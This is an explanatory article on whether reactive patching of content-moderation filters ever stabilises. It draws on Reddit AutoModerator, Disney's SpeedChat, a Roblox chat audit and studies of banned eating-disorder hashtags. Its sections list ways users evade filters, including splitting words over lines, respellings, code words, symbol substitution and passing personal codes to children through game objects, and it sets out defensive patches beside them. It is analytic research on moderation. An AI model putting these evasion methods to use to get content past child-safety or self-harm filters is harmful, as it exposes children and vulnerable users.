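# Does patching a moderation filter after each new evasion ever reach a stable state?

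## What is reactive patching, and what would it mean for it to converge?

A moderation filter is software that checks what people write on an online service and hides, blocks or flags whatever breaks the service's rules. An evasion is a change of wording, spelling or channel that gets a banned message past the filter while readers can still understand it. A patch is a change to the filter meant to stop an observed evasion, and patching is reactive when the operator does it only after an evasion or a complaint. Volunteer forum moderators and companies that run game chat and social networks patch this way. So do AI developers when users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model give help its safeguards should refuse.

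*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes a "reactive" arms race in which an attacker studies the filter and finds a way round it, and the designer then analyses the new samples and updates the filter. According to the paper, this race has made both attacks and countermeasures more varied and sophisticated in spam filtering and malware detection. Whether it can reach a stable state depends on how "stable" is defined.

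### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a small forum bans the invented word "marb". The moderator sets up a filter that splits each message into words and blocks it if any word is exactly "marb". This works for a few days. Then a member replaces the vowel with a digit. Readers know what he means, but the filter finds no match and the message appears.

Another member reports it, and the moderator works out why nothing matched. She could add the new spelling to the list, which would stop only that spelling. She could instead make the filter turn digits back into the letters they resemble before it compares anything, which would also stop some spellings that nobody has tried yet. She picks the broader patch. The time between the first use of the digit and her repair is the exposure window, during which the trick works for anyone who copies it.

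The next day the member puts spaces between the letters. The moderator patches the filter again, so that it deletes all spaces and searches for the four letters anywhere in the text. This blocks the spaced version, but it also blocks any message about marble and any request for a grammar book, because "grammar book" without its space contains the banned string. Meanwhile, the member has started calling the thing "the stone", which the moderator cannot block without banning an ordinary word.

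Moderators on Reddit, a site of volunteer-run forums, follow much the same steps with AutoModerator, a rule-based tool that accounted for 58.9% of the content removed by moderators there in 2021. Song, Lee and colleagues (2022) interviewed five of them for *ModSandbox* and divided the work into finding an error and updating the rule. Both parts were harder than the marb example suggests. The moderators could not estimate what a rule would do before they switched it on, so two of them tested rules by posting trial messages from fake accounts. One sometimes could not tell which word in a comment had triggered a removal. Song and colleagues built a tool that runs a draft rule over existing posts first. This helps with spellings already in use, but existing posts contain no examples of evasions that users have yet to invent.

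People who patch filters describe the work as ongoing. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of online hate against disabled people, one creator said she was "constantly updating" her word filters with new variations. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, found that players whose messages were filtered reworded them and tried again in a "sustained adversarial cycle".

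### Types of filter and how operators patch them

The marb filter is a blocklist, which bans the listed items and permits everything else. Operators patch a blocklist by adding entries or by replacing an entry with a pattern that matches related spellings. AutoModerator rules can combine several of these patterns with other conditions, such as account age or post length. A blocklist is easy to inspect, and a moderator can usually explain to a user why it removed a post.

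An allowlist permits only the items on it, as in a children's game where players choose from a menu of preset phrases. Users can't evade it by misspelling, because any unlisted spelling is blocked, so they have to give permitted phrases a second meaning. The operator patches an allowlist by removing a phrase that users have turned into code, or by adding one after somebody complains that they cannot say something harmless. Many blocklists also include a small allowlist of exceptions. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name, because the filter matched words by sound and "wh" in Māori is usually pronounced like an "f". The town added its name to the list of exceptions.

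A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to messages that people have labelled as acceptable or not, so it has no list to edit. It gives each new message a score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Biggio and colleagues describe patching a classifier by retraining it on newly collected evasions or by adding features, which are measurable properties of a message that could reveal the evasion. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists timely detection of new attacks, frequent retraining and expert checks on the classifier's decisions as the parts of a reactive defence, and notes that in some applications this can work better than a purely preventive approach. The expert checks matter because retraining can change the scores of many messages at once, so a patch may stop variants that nobody reported but may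 also let through something that the previous version blocked.

The newest filters use large language models. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional Reddit tool that uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a forum's rule, whereas AutoModerator usually matches words and patterns. Reddit has tested Rules Hub in over 700 communities, and moderators decide whether it flags suspected violations or removes them. Developers can patch a language-model filter by rewriting its prompt or adding the misjudged message to the prompt as an example.

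Patching a filter is difficult even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments. The comments came from a fixed collection, so commenters could not adapt to the filters. Participants spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: writing rules, labelling examples to train a classifier, and prompting a language model. Prompting generally produced a better filter sooner, mainly because it caught more of the unwanted comments. But its performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants struggled to refine their filters step by step with all three methods.

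### The two kinds of error

A false negative is banned content that the filter lets through, and a false positive is harmless content that it blocks. The false negative rate is the share of all banned messages that get through, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that get blocked. Harmless messages usually far outnumber banned ones, so even a small false positive rate can affect a lot of people. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a 1% false positive rate means the filter blocks 10,000 of them.

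The best-known kind of false positive is the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter blocks an innocent word because it contains a banned string. In 1996 the internet provider AOL would not let residents of the English town of Scunthorpe register, because four consecutive letters in the name spell an obscenity. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) recounts that customer support told one user to spell the town with an "o" instead of the "u". "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense," a spokeswoman told the local newspaper, adding that technicians were working to remove the block. A reader of the RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about the hazards of computing, pointed out that the new spelling contained a French vulgarity with the same meaning.

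Hurried patches are a common cause of this. In February 2018, Google's shopping search displayed weapons that its policy prohibited. Google quickly patched the search, but the patch blocked searches for glue guns, Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine.

Complaints can also loosen a filter. The American Civil Liberties Union reported, in *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), that AOL had banned the word "breast" and agreed to reverse the ban after several days of protest by breast cancer patients. A single person with a blocked post has less influence than those patients, who were numerous, angry and already online together. Any reader can report a banned message that got through, but a wrongly removed post is usually visible only to its author and the moderators. Song and colleagues found that moderators learned of such removals when the author wrote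 to them or when they searched the tool's log, which one moderator admitted he did not often do. An operator who patches in response to complaints will therefore tend to hear more about false negatives than about false positives.

Operators trade missed abuse against wrongly blocked material. Smith quotes Matt Cutts of Google on a search filter that had hidden the Sussex Archaeological Society. Cutts defended the filter in 2004, saying that people who switched it on were mostly happy for it to err on the side of caution. But a filter can also make both errors often. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's moderation tool, in private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used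 sensitive words to teach or encourage. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages, AutoMod removed every one, so it was evidently relying on the slurs, a problem that a stricter setting does little to fix.

### Five outcomes that "converge" can describe

The strongest kind of convergence is a stable rule set. The moderator makes one last patch and never needs another, even though people keep trying to post "marb".

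In a weaker kind of convergence, the filter's failure rate falls towards zero without reaching it. New evasions keep appearing, but each is rarer than the last, and the time between patches grows.

Patching can also go on forever while the share of banned messages that gets through stays roughly steady, because users find new evasions about as fast as the moderator blocks them. The moderator may still find patching worthwhile if that share is low and would rise as soon as she stopped.

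In a cycle, old evasions start working again. For example, the moderator might remove the space-deleting patch because people complained about marble, which lets the spaced spelling through again. Or she might retrain a classifier on only recent messages, so that it no longer reliably catches tricks from two years ago.

Finally, a filter can stop failing because it blocks nearly everything. Counted in missed messages alone, this looks like a complete success.

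*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the reactive arms race as one that "continues in perpetuity". If that is right, the filter's rules never stabilize, but its failure rate could still fall, level off or cycle, and these outcomes would affect users very differently. Telling the possible outcomes apart takes more than one measurement.

| Outcome | New patches | Share of banned messages getting through | Share of harmless messages blocked | Evasions now getting through |
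|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rule set | Stop, while attempts continue | Zero, or a level the operator accepts | Low | None that call for a patch |
| Falling failure rate | Continue, at longer intervals | Keeps shrinking | Low | Mostly new and rare |
| Steady level of failures | Continue at a similar pace | Roughly constant, above zero | Can stay low | Mostly new |
| Returning evasions | Continue, with old patches repeated | Rises and falls, or looks constant | May rise and fall too | Mostly seen before |
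| Blocking nearly everything | May stop | Near zero | Very high | Almost none |

User reports cannot fill in this table because they omit the evasions nobody reported and most of the harmless posts that were blocked. The operator needs a random sample of all messages, including the blocked ones, labelled by people, and a new sample for each measurement. Old test data is not enough. Biggio and colleagues note that standard tests assume a filter will receive the same mix of messages in use as it was designed for, and an adversary who adapts breaks that assumption. This change in messages over time is one form of drift, and it means a filter can catch all of last year's evasions but miss most of this year's.

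Even in a good sample, the number of banned messages getting through may fall because users have moved to another service, so the operator also has to estimate how many people are still trying. Some odd spellings also come from people with no banned content to post. In May 2020 Twitter's filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, a British political adviser, out of its trending topics, and misspellings of it trended instead. According to the report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, Twitter's own auto-complete was offering users the misspelled versions. A quiet year is equally consistent with a stable rule set and with a failure rate that is still falling slowly, and only a longer record can distinguish the two.

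### What the outcome depends on

Five quantities recur in the evidence on whether patching settles.

- How many evasions exist. The respellings of "marb" that a reader can still recognise may be a long list but a finite one. Nicknames and newly coined code words have no obvious limit.
- How costly each evasion is to the user. Swapping a letter for a digit takes no effort, while a code word is useless until the readers have learned it.
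- How far a patch generalises: whether it stops one spelling, a whole family of spellings, or the underlying meaning however someone expresses it.
- How fast each side moves. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) puts this as two lengths of time. Reactive security tries to shorten the time it takes to detect and fix an attack; proactive security, which anticipates attacks before they happen, tries to lengthen the time an attacker needs. Evasions also spread between users. Smith quotes the video maker Tom Scott on school filters: once one pupil knows the way round, all of that pupil's friends do too.
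- Whether anyone complains. If the sender and all the readers are happy with a message, nobody reports it, and a moderator who relies on reports has nothing to patch.

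## How have players got round game chat filters?

Game chat is live, so a player sees at once whether a message has got through and can try again a few seconds later. Many players are children. To protect them, some operators have replaced free typing with a short list of permitted words or sentences, but players have got round those lists too.

### Disney's search for safe chat

In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world for children tied to its film *Hercules*. It consulted Electric Communities, whose founders had worked on Habitat, an early virtual world from Lucasfilm. One of the founders, Randy Farmer, recalls in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007) that he asked how Disney would decide whether a message was a problem. The answer was, "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed."

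That standard allows no false negatives, even for messages that no child would think to report. Farmer and his colleagues already believed that text filters could not solve this kind of problem. They told Disney that HercWorld could not have chat because meeting the standard would make moderation exorbitantly expensive.

Someone from Disney then suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager objected. The manager had come from Knowledge Adventure, a children's software company that had already tried the idea for KA-Worlds, a project meant to connect sick children in hospitals. The team there had spent several weeks on drop-down menus that offered basic grammar and harmless nouns such as cars and animals. The team abandoned the menus after the first 14-year-old boy to test them took only minutes to compose an obscene sentence about a long-necked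 giraffe and a fluffy white bunny.

Farmer heard this story in a meeting and published it about eleven years later, so some details may be embellished. But the weakness it describes is real. Every word in the boy's sentence was on the allowlist, and the obscenity came from how he combined them. A menu of 200 words with five slots to fill allows 320 billion combinations, which is too many for designers to review.

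HercWorld was never made. Farmer's company later built a chat for Zoog Disney, a block of programmes for pre-teens, in which children chose from dozens of complete sentences. Disney ran it for about six months, then revived the idea in 2002 as SpeedChat, the standard way to talk in its online game Toontown. Players picked a subject and then a sentence from a submenu, and the game filled in details such as the items they were looking for. SpeedChat avoided the giraffe problem because Disney had written every sentence.

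With a parent's permission, two Toontown players could also type freely to each other if one gave the other a secret code. Disney expected children to print their codes and swap them on the playground, so anyone with a child's code would be someone the child knew. SpeedChat was supposed to stop players from passing codes inside the game. But soon after the launch, Toontown gave players houses with movable furniture. Players invited each other home and arranged the furniture or pictures to form each character of the code, which the guest wrote down and confirmed with a stock "Okay". A former player who commented on the Habitat Chronicles post remembered that players more commonly showed a digit by jumping that many times, and a letter by choosing a phrase that began with it.

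Farmer predicted this in 1996. When a designer mentioned that children in HercWorld could push blocks to solve puzzles, Farmer replied that "if you can put down objects, you've got chat" and that the children would push the blocks into words or phone numbers.

Each time Disney closed one channel, players moved the message to another. Players can send a message through anything that one of them can change and another can see, once they agree on a code. Two distinguishable signals are enough, and a menu of 36 phrases has one for every letter and digit. SpeedChat therefore only slowed unapproved messages. A slow channel was good enough, because players needed to send only one short code to unlock ordinary typing. To stop this by patching, Disney would have had to restrict furniture, then jumping, then whatever else players could see each other do, leaving little of the game for children to play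 together.

SpeedChat still made some abuse much harder. A stranger could no longer type an insult at any child who walked past, and passing a code took patience and cooperation from both players. But because both players cooperated, neither had a reason to complain. Farmer does not say how many players passed codes this way, or whether Disney tried to stop them.

### Allowlists that let children type

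Many children's games chose a compromise between menus and free typing. In a 2014 blog post, Lana Yarosh described the usual version, which accepts only dictionary words and excludes some of those, such as numbers and place names. Her main example, the quest game Petpet Park, combined a strict allowlist with people who monitored the chat live.

One child there got round a ban on discussing where players lived by stringing together short permitted words that sounded like the name of a country when read aloud, and by describing other places by their landmarks. Yarosh had also seen children spell out names with the first letters of permitted words, show their age by repeating a single letter, and identify a school with a riddle about the person it was named after.

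Some of these evasions are much easier to patch than others. Typing one letter per line worked on some sites, but Petpet Park did not allow it. A rule against long runs of the same letter would stop children from counting that way, with little effect on anyone else. The riddles are harder to patch because they use ordinary words in their ordinary meanings, and another child understands them from a fact both children know. To remove every word that could be used in such a riddle, an operator would have to remove most of the dictionary.

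The live monitor in Petpet Park understood the conversation and removed the child from the server almost immediately. Yarosh thought allowlists worked only with this kind of monitoring, and that even a quick monitor might arrive after the child had revealed something. She described what she had noticed as an enthusiast of these games and gave no counts, so her examples don't show how common the evasions were.

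### What the Roblox audit recorded

Roblox is a platform where people, many of them children, play games made by other users. Players type their own chat messages, sending an average of 6.1 billion a day according to *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025). An automated filter checks each message before other players see it and replaces blocked text, which may be a single word or the whole line, with hash signs.

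Kaushik and Hasan's audit found that players whose messages were filtered reworded them and tried again. Roblox offers researchers no tool for collecting chat, so the team recorded it on video. They joined public servers of four popular games, Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP, in versions for ages 9 and up and 13 and up. They recorded 336 hours at various times in 2024 and 2025 and used software to turn the chat window into text. They also transcribed two hours of video by hand as a check, and found that the software had recovered about 92% of the lines.

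The paper reports 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, and says the filter masked all or part of 88,273 lines. Its counts for the separate games add up to different totals, 1,941,005 messages and 88,723 masked lines. Either way, the filter masked between 4% and 5% of lines. The rate ranged from 3% in Adopt Me! to just over 6% in Berry Avenue.

To find out what the filter had missed, Kaushik and Hasan divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and used a language model to pick out blocks that looked unsafe. They then judged a sample of 440 of these themselves and confirmed that 322 were unsafe. The filter usually caught common swear words, but it let through sexual content, threats, harassment and attempts to gain a child's trust or move the child to another app. Much of this was harmful only in context. For example, asking another player's age is normal, but it becomes worrying when the same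 person asks for an address a few lines later.

In a separate part of the audit, the team studied evasion. They found users with at least seven masked messages, sorted them by game and by how much of their chat the filter had masked, and read their full histories. They stopped after 12,612 messages from 94 people, when further users showed nothing new. They grouped what they found into six kinds of evasion, and the table lists each kind with a patch that would stop more than a single example.

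| Kind of evasion | What the user changes | A broader patch |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting over lines | Spreads a word or sentence over several messages | Check the sender's recent lines together |
| Rewording | Puts the same content in a different order or form | Judge the meaning of the sentence |
| Respelling | Adds, drops or swaps letters, often keeping the sound | Match words approximately |
| Code words | Uses an abbreviation or substitute that readers can guess | Keep a current list of slang, or use the context |
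| Substituted symbols | Replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them | Turn the symbols back into letters before matching |
| Probing | Tries one variant after another until something appears | Look for repeated attempts after a block |

Splitting words was the most common form of evasion in the sample. In one exchange, a player asked another, who had just said they were young, for a phone number. When the filter masked the request, the player sent the key word in two pieces on the next two lines. Neither piece meant much alone, so a filter that checks one line at a time had little to detect.

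Kaushik and Hasan recommend checking conversations instead of single messages, but acknowledge that doing this for everyone would take far more computing. They suggest reserving the slower, more careful checks for users the filter has already blocked many times, since a small group of users sent most of the masked messages. Joining one line to the next can also produce false positives through accidental matches, as deleting spaces did on the marb forum.

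The six kinds of evasion overlap, and players combined them. One player tried to name another chat app, but the filter masked the name. The player then tried an abbreviation, complained in the chat about the masking, and described the name in parts over several lines. This sequence included probing, a code word and splitting, so a patch against any one of them would have left the player with the other two.

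### What a mask tells the sender

Roblox masks disallowed chat text with hash signs, which it wants users to notice. According to its *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the signs appear in real time and help people understand when something they have typed is not allowed. This helps a child who has broken a rule by accident, but it is just as useful to someone breaking it on purpose, because it shows them which wording the filter blocks.

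Suppose the marb forum were a game, and a player typed "anyone selling marb today". If the filter replaces only the third word with hash signs, the player knows which word to change. If it masks the whole line, the player has to send it in parts to find the problem, which takes longer but is not difficult. Either way, the player immediately sees whether the next attempt worked, and doesn't need to know whether the filter is a blocklist or a trained classifier.

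In the audit, other players could often guess a masked word from the rest of the sentence, so some partly blocked messages were still understood. Those players could also see which variant finally got through and use it themselves.

Roblox keeps the workings of its filters secret in other settings. In 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked the company how it protected children from strangers. Roblox removed technical details from the published version of its reply, saying bad actors could use them to circumvent its controls. Players can still learn some of what a filter blocks by watching which text it masks.

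Players would learn less about what gets blocked from a silent filter, which would show a message as normal to its sender and hide it from everyone else. The sender would have to infer the block from the lack of a reply. But children who had made an honest mistake wouldn't know why nobody was answering. Since March 2026 Roblox has replaced some masked profanity with milder wording, and everyone in the chat still sees a notice that the text has changed.

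The mask also gives players a speed advantage, because they can make a new attempt in seconds. Roblox says its rule-based filters can block new material within minutes in response to news events, but updating a trained model takes new examples, labels and another round of training. Roblox acknowledged in 2025 that training "isn't instantaneous" and said it was exploring rules that an AI system would write directly from user reports. Such rules would shorten the time that reported evasions keep getting through.

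Blocking a message can prompt a player to find a new evasion, but it can also help the operator find that evasion. *Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) describes how the company collects training examples for its filter against personally identifiable information, such as phone numbers and social media names. One of its two most effective methods was to look at users whom the filter had blocked in some conversations but not in the ones that followed, because those later conversations were more likely to contain wording that had got past the filter. People labelled them, and Roblox trained the next version of the filter on the results.

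### What the audit can't tell

Kaushik and Hasan conclude that users will invent new tactics after any improvement in moderation. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how much got past the filter before and after a known patch, which they did not do. They pooled recordings from 2024 and 2025 and did not know when Roblox changed its filters, although Roblox introduced a new filter for personal information in late 2024. They saw users adapt to individual blocks within a conversation, while the filter may have stayed the same throughout.

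The team chose only users who had seen at least seven masks, so the 94 histories exclude anyone who saw one and gave up. This makes evasion look more persistent than it is among players in general. The sample also leaves out anyone who knew a working code word from the start and so never saw a mask. Kaushik and Hasan do not report how many attempts of each kind there were or what share succeeded, so the audit gives no attack success rate.

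Some of the apparent respellings may be accidents, because young players misspell words without meaning to evade the filter, and the transcription software sometimes misread letters. The software also deleted lines that were more than 85% similar to another line, to avoid counting a message twice while it stayed on screen. This could have removed some real retries in which a user changed only one letter.

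In the other part of the audit, the screening model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in a hand-labelled test. The paper gives both 72.4% and 71.43% for its recall, the share of unsafe conversations it found. The researchers therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the unsafe chat in the four games. The study did not cover private servers, and all the recordings date from before January 2026, when Roblox began to require a facial age check for chat.

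Roblox does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* reported the findings in May 2026 without any comment from the company. Two documents published for other reasons partly answer the audit's criticisms. The audit infers from the visible chat that Roblox takes little account of a user's past behaviour, but Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that repeated violations can bring harsher penalties, which a researcher watching the chat window would not necessarily see. ROOST, an organisation that shares open safety tools, describes a Roblox system called Sentinel that adds up weak warning signs across a user's recent messages and passes suspicious patterns to investigators. Sentinel is aimed at harms that develop slowly, such as grooming. Neither document gives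 a figure for how much the filter still misses.

### Is the filter getting better?

No game operator appears to have published the share of banned messages that get past its filter, measured in the same way on fresh samples over several years. Those measurements would be needed to tell whether patching ever reaches a stable state. Roblox has released more data than most operators, but progress is still hard to judge from its figures without such a series.

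Roblox's transparency reports mostly count what the company caught. The *California AB 587 Transparency Report* lists 13.6 million flagged chat items for the third quarter of 2023, in categories covering harassment, hate speech and extremism. The European report counts nearly 2 million pieces of content removed on Roblox's own initiative in 2025. Neither report estimates how much got through. A rise in removals may mean that the filter improved or that users posted more banned material.

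A fall in the number of filtered messages is just as ambiguous. In one experiment, Roblox showed players warnings and gave them time-outs, and filtered chat messages fell by 5%. Some players had probably decided to behave, and others may have found wording that the filter did not catch. Penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%, which makes better behaviour the likelier explanation.

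Estimates of the amount of banned material also differ by source. Roblox said its systems had detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded between February and December 2024, while Kaushik and Hasan saw masks on more than 4% of chat lines. The company's figure covers images and audio as well as text, and the audit covers four sociable games, but a gap of several hundredfold suggests that Roblox does not count every mask as a violation.

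The filter for personal information has the most detailed record. In November 2025 Roblox reported that the filter caught 98% of violations in an English test set and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless samples. In March 2026 the company announced that sending uncertain cases to larger AI models had cut the filter's misses to a twentieth of their previous level. It did not publish the level before or after, so the drop could have been from 2% of messages to 0.1%, or from 0.02% to 0.001%.

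Roblox has since released a second version of this filter and compared it with the first. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really break the rule:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter scores 100% only if it catches every violation and flags no acceptable messages. The first version scored 63.41% and the second 90.52% on what Roblox calls a refreshed internal test. The first had scored 94.34% on the company's earlier English test, so users might seem to have learned to evade it within about a year.

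The change in the test probably explains much of that drop. The first version scored only 83.10% on an earlier test in all languages, according to Roblox's documentation for it. Roblox built the new version for 189 languages instead of 17, and it considers other people's messages in the conversation, whereas the old version received only the target user's. Some of the remaining difference may be drift. To measure that, Roblox would need to leave one version unchanged and test it every month on a random sample of new messages.

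In July 2025 Roblox said its latest voice chat filter had 92% higher recall than the original, at a 1% false positive rate. Roblox (2026) reports that the third version, released in 2026, has a recall of 61% at the same false positive rate, so it misses about two violations in five. On the languages the second version supported, the improvement was 14%. The gains seem to be shrinking while the filter still misses many violations, but the tests may have differed, and the company does not say how many of the missed violations were deliberate evasions.

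In August 2026 Roblox published a set of artificial conversations built around known ways of hiding personal information, which lets outsiders compare filters on the same evasions. The first version of Roblox's filter scores about 65% on it and the second about 89%. The newer filter therefore handles known tricks better, but a fixed test can't measure how long players take to find new ones. Roblox has also run several versions side by side against the same simulated attackers, partly because its ordinary tests had become too easy to show differences between them. It has not published how often those attackers got through.

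## What happened after platforms banned hashtags and words?

Unlike players in a game chat, who write for whoever is nearby, people on social networks often write for strangers who first have to find the post. Hashtags, which are labels that start with a hash sign, help because anyone who searches for one sees posts from accounts they don't follow. They are also simple for the platform to ban.

In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of Tumblr blogs that glorified extreme thinness. As Gerrard (2018) recounts in *Beyond the hashtag*, by May Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced measures against pro-eating-disorder posts, which promote eating disorders or treat them as a lifestyle. All three began showing a public service message to people who searched for certain tags, and Instagram stopped returning any results for some of them.

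### Altered hashtags on Instagram

In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied how Instagram users altered the spelling of 17 pro-eating-disorder tags after the platform moderated them. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, they found an average of about 40 variants per tag. The variants grew more complex over time, for example by changing several letters instead of one.

Communities that used variants of the banned hashtags had 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders. The other tags on their posts also expressed more toxicity, self-harm and vulnerability. Chancellor and colleagues concluded that the pro-eating-disorder communities were "active and thriving" despite the bans.

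About two years after the bans, users were still inventing spellings, so Instagram had not reached a stable rule set. It is much less clear whether the bans made the communities more extreme. The engagement figures compare people who used altered tags with people who used the originals, and people who learned a misspelling to keep taking part were probably more committed than average to begin with. If a ban drives away casual users, average engagement rises even if the remaining users behave as they did before.

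Total engagement can fall even when engagement per post rises. Suppose the marb forum had 1,000 posts a week with an average of 10 likes each, and after a ban it has 400 posts under altered spellings with an average of 12 likes. Engagement per post has risen by 20%, but total likes have fallen from 10,000 to 4,800. The 15% to 30% difference on Instagram is compatible with a fall like this, and also with no fall. Even a full count of posts under every spelling would be hard to interpret, because Instagram grew many times over between 2011 and 2014.

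A control group would have helped. Instagram banned searches for some tags and only attached warnings to others, so a study could compare the two groups before and after the change. It could also follow tags of similar size on a subject that Instagram left alone. People misspell tags by accident or for fun, and these control tags would show how many of the 40 variants might have appeared without a ban. They would also show whether posting about eating disorders grew more slowly than the rest of the site.

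The date of each ban would also help, since a new spelling that appears the week after a ban is probably a response to it. But Instagram published no full list of banned terms, and Gerrard notes that the terms varied from day to day.

### Posts with no hashtag

Gerrard looked for posts that a study of hashtags would miss. She opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr. On Instagram, she searched for people instead of hashtags, because the company had not restricted searches for usernames and profiles containing pro-eating-disorder terms. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. She read 1,612 posts from the public accounts, and only 561 had a hashtag. On Tumblr, she followed topics related to eating disorders and found blogs through the site's suggestions. She read 20 posts from each of 50 blogs, and 218 of those 1,000 posts had a hashtag.

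In total, 70% of the posts had no tag, so a ban on hashtags could not affect them and a count of altered hashtags would not include them. Users recognised each other by details in their profiles and by the style of their images. Many also wrote in their profiles that they weren't promoting anything, which could reassure a moderator who had only a few seconds to decide.

Gerrard thinks users avoided hashtags because they knew platforms were watching them. That was probably true of some, but she had no figures from before 2012. The Tumblr results also fit this explanation poorly. Instagram blocked some tags completely, while Tumblr only showed a message that users could scroll past, yet the Tumblr posts were less likely to have a tag. Users of the two sites may have had different habits. Her way of finding accounts on Instagram also favoured people who put the relevant words in their profiles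 and so had less need of tags.

Even with the bans, someone already interested in this material could receive more of it without searching, because the platforms recommended it. After Gerrard saved some posts on Instagram, its recommendation system began to suggest similar ones, and Pinterest emailed her related images almost every day. She had posted nothing and had not followed or liked anyone's account.

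The bans did affect searches. Gerrard calls Instagram's hashtag moderation "mostly successful in restricting access" and suggests that it was designed to protect people who were curious but not yet involved. Newcomers who know only the ordinary name for something find nothing when they search for it, while established members no longer need to search. A ban could achieve this while leaving nearly all the posts online, so the platform would have to measure its effect by counting how many people outside the group still see the posts, rather than how many posts survive.

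### Platforms with strict and lax moderation

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compares platforms with different moderation policies, which provides something closer to a control group. It uses 2.6 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023, 14,816 TikTok videos found with the same search terms, and a large sample of posts from 46 Reddit forums. Twitter did little to restrict pro-eating-disorder material at the time. TikTok blocked some searches and sent people to mental health resources instead, and Reddit had banned forums in 2018 for glorifying anorexia.

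On Twitter, people often used explicit pro-anorexia hashtags together and also combined them with tags that glorified self-harm. On TikTok, the hashtags about eating disorders were mostly about recovery and often appeared alongside tags about accepting one's body. The pro-anorexia users on Twitter mainly retweeted each other, while the eating-disorder forums on Reddit had many links to forums about fitness and mental health.

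This is what one would expect if moderation reduced the reach of the banned material, and Lerman and colleagues conclude that it does. Their finding is the best evidence here in favour of bans, but Gerrard's work exposes a weakness in it. They analysed the captions and hashtags of TikTok videos, not the videos themselves. A ban on explicit tags would make the captions look healthier even if people went on posting the same videos. Lerman and colleagues also cite an audit in which TikTok recommended far more toxic videos about eating disorders to people with these disorders than to people without them.

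The comparison covers each platform only after its rules took effect, so it can't show how much changed from before. Some people may also have chosen Twitter because its moderation was lax. The 2026 review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* reports that many kinds of harmful content have migrated to TikTok from older platforms such as Instagram and Facebook. When one platform's total falls, some of the posts may therefore have moved to another.

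Altered spellings can also lead to helpful content. Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, identified 10 hashtags intended to avoid moderation among the 612 that appeared at least 30 times in a TikTok dataset. They watched videos under these tags and found that the five most common often led to advice and encouragement about recovery. Videos under one of the others glorified eating disorders. TikTok had mistakenly blocked searches for a mainstream recovery tag, so people trying to get better also had a reason to misspell it. In the Instagram study, altered tags had led to worse material than the originals, so the two studies give opposite pictures of who uses them.

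Platforms still ban hashtags. In June 2025 TikTok blocked searches for one that had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content", according to a spokesperson quoted by Tubefilter (2025). France's digital minister had complained about the hashtag in April and met the company in early May, according to Net Influencer, so it stayed searchable for more than a month after her complaint. Tom Quinn of the eating disorder charity Beat expected users to find workarounds. He also pointed out that some damaging content had never used the tag (The Washington Times, 2025).

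### How algospeak spreads

Algospeak is the use of substitute words, spellings or symbols to stop an automated system from removing or hiding a post. "Unalive", which means to kill or to die, is among the best-known examples. It spread from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to mental health communities on TikTok, according to WBUR (2026). The linguist Adam Aleksic told Reuters, in *Algospeak*, that creators adopted it because TikTok suppressed the word "kill". The word was already circulating as a joke and its meaning is easy to guess, so nobody had to teach it to the audience.

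A substitute that strangers can easily understand soon spreads outside the group. Aleksic told Illinois Public Media, in *From cool to selfie to slay*, that a Seattle museum had used "unalived" in a text about Kurt Cobain's suicide, and that schoolchildren were using the word in essays about *Hamlet*. By then any moderator could have known it. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) asks why TikTok has not suppressed "unalive" if it really wants to limit videos about murder. Perhaps TikTok tolerates the word because much of the speech that uses it is allowed. An evasion can therefore keep working after it becomes widely known, because the platform still has to decide to patch it.

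Moderators may learn late, or never, about codes used within small groups. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right audio on TikTok, found that few of the problematic posts and accounts disappeared. It suggests that this may be because TikTok relies on users to report posts, and a user who doesn't recognise a coded sound has no reason to report it.

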